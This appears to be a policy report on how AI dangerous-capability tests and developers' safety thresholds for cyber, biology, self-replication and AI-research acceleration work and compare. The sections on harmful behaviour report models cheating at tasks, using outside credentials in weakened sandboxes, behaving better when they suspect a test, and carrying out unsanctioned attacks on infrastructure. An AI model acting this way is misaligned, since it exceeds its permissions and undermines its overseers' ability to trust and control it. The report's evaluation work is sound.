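Governments have started to run such tests together. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was then about to become freely downloadable. The model completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

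AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the designers had left for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. The results of 1 December, with the medians that Constantin (2026) gives in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, were:

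| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. It currently has only two grades as a scale, because each of the three models either always solved it or never did. The two Astra models differed only in time and cost. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. AISI can rank the ranges by difficulty but cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

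Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began like an intruder who already had a foothold. The next version of the test will separately test starting from outside and inside the network. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability but means the result doesn't describe the public product.

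The test may also have been harder because the models had no internet access and the network had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A pass is therefore good evidence that a model has at least this capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

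### Exploit benchmarks

A narrower group of tests covers exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and grades how much control the model gains. It records 16 capabilities in five tiers, which *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) sets out. In the lowest, tier 5, the model only reaches the faulty code. In tier 4 it triggers the fault. In tier 3 it gains access to memory within the browser's protective boundary, and in tier 2 it gains access to memory beyond that boundary. In tier 1 it takes control of what the program runs. The grading program repeats each exploit under varied conditions so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

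This is one of the better designed scales in the field because each tier describes what an attacker would have gained, which makes "tier 2" a more meaningful result than "62 percent". When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, several publicly available models could reach tier 3 but struggled to reach tier 2. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent by September.

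OpenAI did not fully trust the perfect score because the flaws were already public and the model's training data may have included discussions of them. It therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. On this set too, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. That second result is hard to explain by memory, so the improvement is probably real even if the 100 percent score is inflated.

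Irregular avoids the problem of memorised answers by using current software and hardware with no planted flaw. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges into four grades by predicted difficulty:

| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
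| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better at each step from Easy to Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol's small gains could be due to chance, but its results give no evidence that the first three grades differ in difficulty for AI. A success curve assumes that higher grades are harder for every model, which is not true here.

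The grades here also depend on the success rate chosen, and neither 10 nor 50 percent gives a good summary of the table. At 10 percent, the rate in Irregular's own example, both models would be at Hard, although Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. At 50 percent, Astra would drop to Easy and GPT-5.6 Sol would not reach any grade.

Astra's average success rate on Irregular's suite of longer, multi-stage attack scenarios was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored 52 and 51 percent on Irregular's short tasks in avoiding detection. A model can therefore improve sharply in one part of an attack and hardly at all in another, which is a reason to report the parts separately.

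Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, reported that in assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The two findings may be compatible, since the targets and the amount of expert attention differed. But a law that attached duties to attacks on "hardened" systems would have to define the word, because these two testers could currently reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

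Developers can also use such tests to check whether they have made a model less capable. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with this material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 percent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent.

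That reduction reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, but it doubled the share of tasks that the model fails, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The practical benefit seems modest, because an attacker could instead download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count. Anyone with the weights could also train Kimi K3.1 Pro further on the missing material. Because Moonshot wrote and ran the test itself, outsiders can't convert the model's score of 81 percent to anyone else's scale.

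### Biology and chemistry

The cheapest biological tests are sets of questions written by experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to fit their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models at the time, scored 43.8 percent. The experts' score provides a baseline for judging the model's score, but it doesn't define graded levels of capability. The test also doesn't show whether a model that outscores experts would help a beginner who lacks basic laboratory skills, such as using a pipette.

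Protocol tasks are closer to practice. The model writes a full laboratory procedure, and graders judge whether it would work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots models against a baseline set by PhD-level experts on three such tasks, one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. Models are scored by their distance above or below that baseline. This scale is easy to understand, but it stops being informative once most models are well above the baseline, and it doesn't mark where danger begins.

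Uplift trials directly measure how much AI models help people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the models, then compare the results. These trials take a lot of work, and their results can still be uncertain. The laboratory trial with 153 participants was preregistered and ran over the summer of 2025. It had novices attempt a series of practical tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The trial found no significant effect.

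So few people finished that the trial could not have reliably detected even a fairly large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 percent to 13.2, researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. By pooling the individual tasks, which made better use of the data, the researchers estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either hindering people or helping them a lot. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help or that it makes them 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

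The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Researchers need months to recruit participants, run a trial and analyse the results, and developers now replace their leading models within that time. Uplift trials provide the most direct evidence about biological misuse, but their results will probably always be about models that people have stopped using. A regulator deciding about a new model would have to rely on question sets and protocol tasks, and use the trials to judge how much to trust those faster tests.

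### AI research and replication

Tests of AI research assess whether a model can speed up AI development. AISI groups its autonomy tests into simplified AI research, simplified self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers without help), and earlier skills that both would require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time in 2025, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023.

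METR's RE-Bench (2024) compares models directly with people on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. The solution everyone starts from scores 0 and a strong reference solution written in advance scores 1, so a model can get partial credit or exceed 1. The human baseline comes from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

On RE-Bench, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per problem. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents. A rule that took effect when AI "matches human experts" would therefore have applied to these models at two hours but not at eight. The models are now two years old, and current ones can finish some tasks that take people a working week, so an eight-hour human baseline probably no longer shows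 where the best of them fall short. RE-Bench also leaves out research whose results only people can judge.

AISI published a replication test, RepliBench, in 2025. It breaks self-replication into components, such as obtaining computing resources, and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best-performing model AISI tested, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. The number of families fell to nine when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. AISI concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

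Component tests like these are safer than letting a model attempt the whole task, and they show which obstacles remain. However, it is difficult to predict from the component scores how often a model would complete it. If replication requires five components in a row and a model manages each 80 percent of the time, it would complete all five in only 33 percent of attempts. With the same component scores, a model that can notice a failure and try again could succeed in close to 100 percent.

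### Harmful behaviour

The tests described so far measure capability. Tests of propensity produce a rate, such as the share of runs in which a model breaks a rule, and they usually have no levels.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models for security and safety, includes a benchmark of how often models cheat at ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios, records the share of runs in which it cheated, and averages the shares. Of the 20 models so far, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Gray Swan publishes the results but keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. (The tracker also covers safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.)

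Anthropic measures how often a model uses outside credentials or files when it is placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The drop from 39 percent is large enough to matter, but the difference between 3.3 and 3.1 percent amounts to two scenarios in a thousand and shouldn't count in favour of either model. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, so some of its good behaviour could be specific to tests.

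All of these rates depend on the scenarios that the testers chose. Suppose one kind of scenario gives a model a task that it cannot complete honestly, and another gives it a solvable task with a forbidden shortcut. Hypothetical model P cheats in 40 percent of the impossible tasks and 2 percent of the solvable ones. Model Q cheats in 10 and 12 percent. Two testers each write 25 scenarios:

| Mix of scenarios | P's rate | Q's rate |
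| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 impossible, 5 solvable | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 impossible, 20 solvable | 9.6% | 11.6% |

The first tester would report that P cheats three times as often as Q, and the second that Q is slightly worse. Both measurements would be correct, and running more attempts would not bring their results closer together.

OpenAI and AISI got opposite rankings when they tested whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would carry out unsanctioned attacks. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI added decoy targets to the hardest tasks from that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned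 supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when both were told to complete a simulated cyber evaluation.

Both results could be correct. Both testers removed the safeguards that would normally intervene, but OpenAI used real tasks with planted decoys, while AISI had language models simulate the entire situation. OpenAI had also drawn on the Hugging Face incident when it trained Astra to respect restrictions, and its test closely resembled that incident, so the training may have worked best in situations like that one. Because the results differ, a claim such as "Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol" needs to specify the circumstances.

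A model that misbehaves in none of 100 test runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 3 percent in those scenarios, and an AI company's customers may start millions of runs a day. To estimate the rate in actual use, testers would have to sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur there. Developers could do this for ordinary work from their own records, but it would be much harder for the rare situations in which misbehaviour could do severe damage, because the records would contain few or none of them.

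Capability tests also depend on the choice of tasks, but one success is enough to show that a model can do something, while estimating how often it will do it takes repeated runs. Behaviour rates are therefore most useful for comparing versions of a model on a fixed set of scenarios, as Anthropic does. A legal limit such as "cheats in fewer than 1 percent of runs" would mean little unless the law also specified the scenarios.

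### The tests side by side

| Domain and test | Unit | Number of grades | Tester | Are results public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber: skill-tiered tasks | Share solved in each tier | 4 | AISI | Yes, for selected models |
| Cyber: The Last Ones | Steps completed | 32 | AISI | Yes, for selected models |
| Cyber: Zero Energy | Solved or not, with time and cost | 2 | AISI | Yes, for three OpenAI models |
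| Cyber: ExploitBench | Capabilities shown | 16, in 5 tiers | Lee and Brumley; developers | Yes |
| Cyber: FrontierCyber | Share solved in each grade | 4 | Irregular | Yes, for selected models |
| Cyber: Moonshot's exploit test | Share solved | None | Moonshot | Overall scores |
| Biology: Virology Capabilities Test | Share correct, beside experts' share | None | SecureBio and collaborators | Yes |
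| Biology and chemistry: protocols | Distance from expert baseline | None | AISI | Yes, in charts |
| Biology: novice trial | Difference between two groups | None | Academic and non-profit researchers | Yes |
| AI research: RE-Bench | Score between starting and reference solutions, or above | None (continuous) | METR | Yes |
| Replication: RepliBench | Task families passed | 20 families, unranked | AISI | Yes |
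| Behaviour: cheating | Share of runs | None | Gray Swan | Yes, but scenarios are private |
| Behaviour: weakened sandbox | Share of scenarios | None | Anthropic | Overall rates |

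## The danger levels that developers define and assign

Most leading developers decide what test results like these mean for a model's release under a safety framework, a published policy that states their capability thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Two, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores. The others mostly define each threshold in a sentence or two of ordinary language, so someone has to judge whether a model meets it.

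### What the levels mean

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical one creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability, but one with Critical capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

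Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum capability a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. It sets the levels as if there were no mitigations, much as nuclear analysts assume that an accident happens without preventive controls. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

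None of the twelve companies is Chinese. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning, and crossing the red line means the risk is intolerable. Developers can release green models routinely. They need to apply stronger mitigations to yellow models and control their release, and they should suspend development or release of red ones. The laboratory's first tests found no model over a red line.

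Definitions of uplift can sound alike but use different baselines. For its High level in biology, OpenAI counts the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. DeepMind counts harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. For its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best models of 2023. A model exactly as helpful as the best of 2023 would provide no uplift by Anthropic's baseline but might provide some by the other two. An advantage of a fixed date is that small improvements add up, whereas a long series of them might never reach a threshold if developers compared each model only with its predecessor.

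### What Anthropic kept and dropped

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023 and modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on biosafety levels. Each ASL was a set of safeguards that a model needed once it reached a certain capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

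Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following those recommendations unilaterally.

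Four thresholds remain:

| Threshold | What reaches it |
| --- | --- |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough reliance, access and skill to make sabotage with catastrophic effects plausible |
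| Automated research | Replacing, or dramatically accelerating, large teams of top researchers |

The third threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it, so the same model could cross it inside an AI company but not elsewhere. ASLs remain mainly in the term "ASL-3 protections", Anthropic's name for the filters, access controls and security measures that it promises to maintain or improve for the weapons thresholds. For all four thresholds, the policy recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument" for safety instead of using an ASL, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will be decisive or which safeguards will be enough.

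Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The rewrite also made the policy harder to check, because outsiders now have to judge whether Anthropic's argument is strong instead of whether it met a listed standard.

### Cyber thresholds side by side

The rewrite also removed cyberattacks from Anthropic's thresholds. The previous version had described a worrying level of cyber capability without setting a definite threshold or specifying the safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities, but its policy doesn't commit it to adding safeguards, whatever the results. This table paraphrases definitions from that paper and from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*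 (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. A zero-day is a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

| Developer and level | What a model has to do | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of practical flaws | Nothing stated |
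| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Nothing stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon, critical threshold | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Other public research and tools |
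| Meta, three outcomes | Take over a well-protected corporate network, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or cause widespread economic damage through fraud | Whether AI uniquely enables it |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No threshold | – |

A model could meet OpenAI's High definition but not DeepMind's, or the reverse. For example, a model might be able to break into reasonably hardened company networks from start to finish, but cost as much and succeed as often as the criminals who already sell this service. It could meet OpenAI's definition because it automates the operation, but it doesn't meet DeepMind's if it causes few attacks that would not have happened anyway. Another model might be unable to attack anything by itself but good at coaching criminals past the step where they usually get stuck. It could add enough severe harm to meet DeepMind's definition,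 but fall short of OpenAI's because it doesn't automate anything.

According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI defines its level by what the model can do, and DeepMind defines its level by the added harm. The Frontier Model Forum nonetheless classifies DeepMind's as a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues think the two levels describe roughly the same harm and that a common minimum is feasible, though setting one would require converting both into expected harm. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at DeepMind or Anthropic.

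Each approach leaves something for the company to settle. A cyber range can provide evidence on whether a model meets OpenAI's definition, but OpenAI still has to decide what "reasonably hardened" means, and Irregular and OpenAI have already reported different results for GPT-6 Astra against hardened targets. To apply its definition, DeepMind also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and what they would have done without it. Amazon measures uplift over public tools, and that baseline changes. If a rival releases an equally capable open model, Amazon's model provides less uplift even though its capabilities haven't changed.

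### Who assigns a level, and on what evidence

The developer assigns the level. Under Anthropic's policy, the research threshold is met "if we determine" that a model satisfies its conditions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the analyses of possible harms that the thresholds are based on. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) describes some outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, has been able to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

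External reviewers depend heavily on what developers give them. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, its main evidence was Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

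Such evidence often leaves it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, since better elicitation might reveal more capability. Developers have sometimes applied a level because they could not rule it out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without determining that the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Shanghai AI Laboratory likewise could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

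Assigning a level before there is proof that a model has reached it is a sensible way to choose safeguards, because a company that waits for proof may already have released the dangerous capability. But it makes the labels harder to interpret. Suppose two companies each think there is a 30 percent chance that their model has crossed a threshold. One applies the level whenever the chance exceeds 10 percent, and the other only when it exceeds 50 percent. They would publish different labels on the same evidence, and a regulator who saw only the labels would wrongly conclude that the first company's model was more dangerous.

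### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

In 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated research in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. The company would then have to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore published one for Opus 4.6, even though it had not assigned the level that would have required a similar document.

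METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report and found the evidence generally clear (METR, 2026). It was more critical of the automated-research section in Anthropic's first general risk report, which came out later in February under the rewritten policy. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's section relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey about the use of AI models, none of which the public could examine in full.

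The survey was a particular weakness. METR (2026) criticised its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic may well have been right about Opus 4.6, but outsiders had little basis for checking.

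Version 3.4 of the policy no longer has the lower threshold. It has a single threshold for automated research, although it says that earlier or more measurable ones might be sensible. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated.

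### Anthropic's acceleration threshold in November 2026

A model can reach the current threshold in two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, there could be a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. The new rate must also be twice the fastest that it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
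- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, partly because researchers would still have to wait for training runs.

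In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so the public wording was more definite than the evidence justified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

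METR published that review on 5 November with the results of a broader, 11-week investigation. Its staff had studied scores for unreleased models, training and staffing data, and employee surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees. They had not asked to use the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how much the figure varies:

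| Basis of the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 |
| 95% or similar interval for uncertainty in models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Values that would not have surprised the team | 1.3 to 3 |

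The interval in the second row does not account for the choice of which models to include. The third row shows how large the problem of unequal steps in capability indices is, since METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the increase that followed. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

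METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. On the main analysis, the pace without AI's contribution would then be about 1.2 times the earlier pace. Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence, and they again show why a staff survey is a poor basis for a capability level.

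Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a real concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

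Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold. The published figures alone don't establish this, because METR compared the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended stretch without significant help from AI. For example, if progress averaged 10 index points a year over METR's period but reached 13 in the fastest stretch, a current pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.5 times the fastest.

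On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, in an amended filing for its planned share sale. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows this. A forecast gives more time to prepare than a measurement would, which matters when progress is accelerating. But no test result determines when a company starts to expect a doubling, and a more optimistic or less candid company could look at the same data and not declare the threshold met.

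Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, systematically assess its models' alignment, improve its own search for jailbreaks, and publish risk reports for outside review. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding and call for a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the models to cause catastrophic harm.

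### Gradings of the frameworks and the case for judgement

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could close much of the shortfall with existing methods.

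All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Most also used phrases like "may consider", which left them discretion over major steps such as pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind.

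These grades predate Anthropic's rewrite, and they measure companies' written commitments, not their actions. They also depend on the choice of criteria, which came from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit. A score of 34 percent therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic has controlled a third of the risk. The finding that the thresholds are vague is more robust, because anyone can check it against the texts, and the developers largely agree with it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" uplift, and that this makes their thresholds harder to compare.

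Developers defend this discretion by arguing that nobody yet knows enough to write a better rule. Training compute is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly, while a direct limit on risk requires estimates that nobody can make reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise. Microsoft, which sorts capabilities into four levels from low to critical, says qualitative definitions give it flexibility while the understanding of risk is still developing.

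Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Anthropic reported in a 2024 review of its first year under the policy that it had replaced the placeholder tests named in the policy with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The policy had also called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with six times the resources became dangerous. Anthropic found that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. A fixed score would have held up just as poorly, given how quickly models have saturated the cyber tests.

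This is a good reason to let people revise the tests and weigh the results, but a much weaker one for giving the final decision to the company that wants to sell the model. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

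## Converting different thresholds into expected harm

An analyst could compare OpenAI's capability-based cyber levels with Google DeepMind's harm-based one by estimating the extra harm a model would cause at the point where each level begins, in a common unit such as dollars a year. OpenAI's policy describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the policy doesn't explicitly link this description to its capability thresholds.

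### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Older industries often limit risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

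A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself. A regulator can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, and so be equally strict about both. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. However, risks are much harder to estimate than capabilities are to test. There is little data on past AI incidents, so the estimates depend on modelling and expert opinion, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate.

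Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much harm is acceptable, then maps how a model could cause it and looks for the capability at which the estimated harm would exceed the limit. It then relies mainly on that capability threshold for everyday decisions. Until risk estimates improve, they should inform these decisions but not determine them.

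The limit should apply to the absolute increase in harm, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also has to specify the baseline against which the increase is measured. If companies could include their competitors' future models in the baseline, each could justify being reckless by predicting that the others would be reckless too.

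### The expected-harm calculation

Anterola and colleagues tried this in July 2026 with the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For misuse, they follow a method from SaferAI that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The analyst chooses attack scenarios, breaks each into parts, and estimates the harm without AI. The next steps are to choose tests that indicate how much AI would help, estimate its effect on each part, and combine the results. For one kind of attack,

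Expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference from the baseline, multiplied by a factor s for how the developer releases the model:

Added harm = s × (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

The subscript 1 means with AI, and 0 means without it. The factor is 1 when anyone can buy access to the model on the developer's servers.

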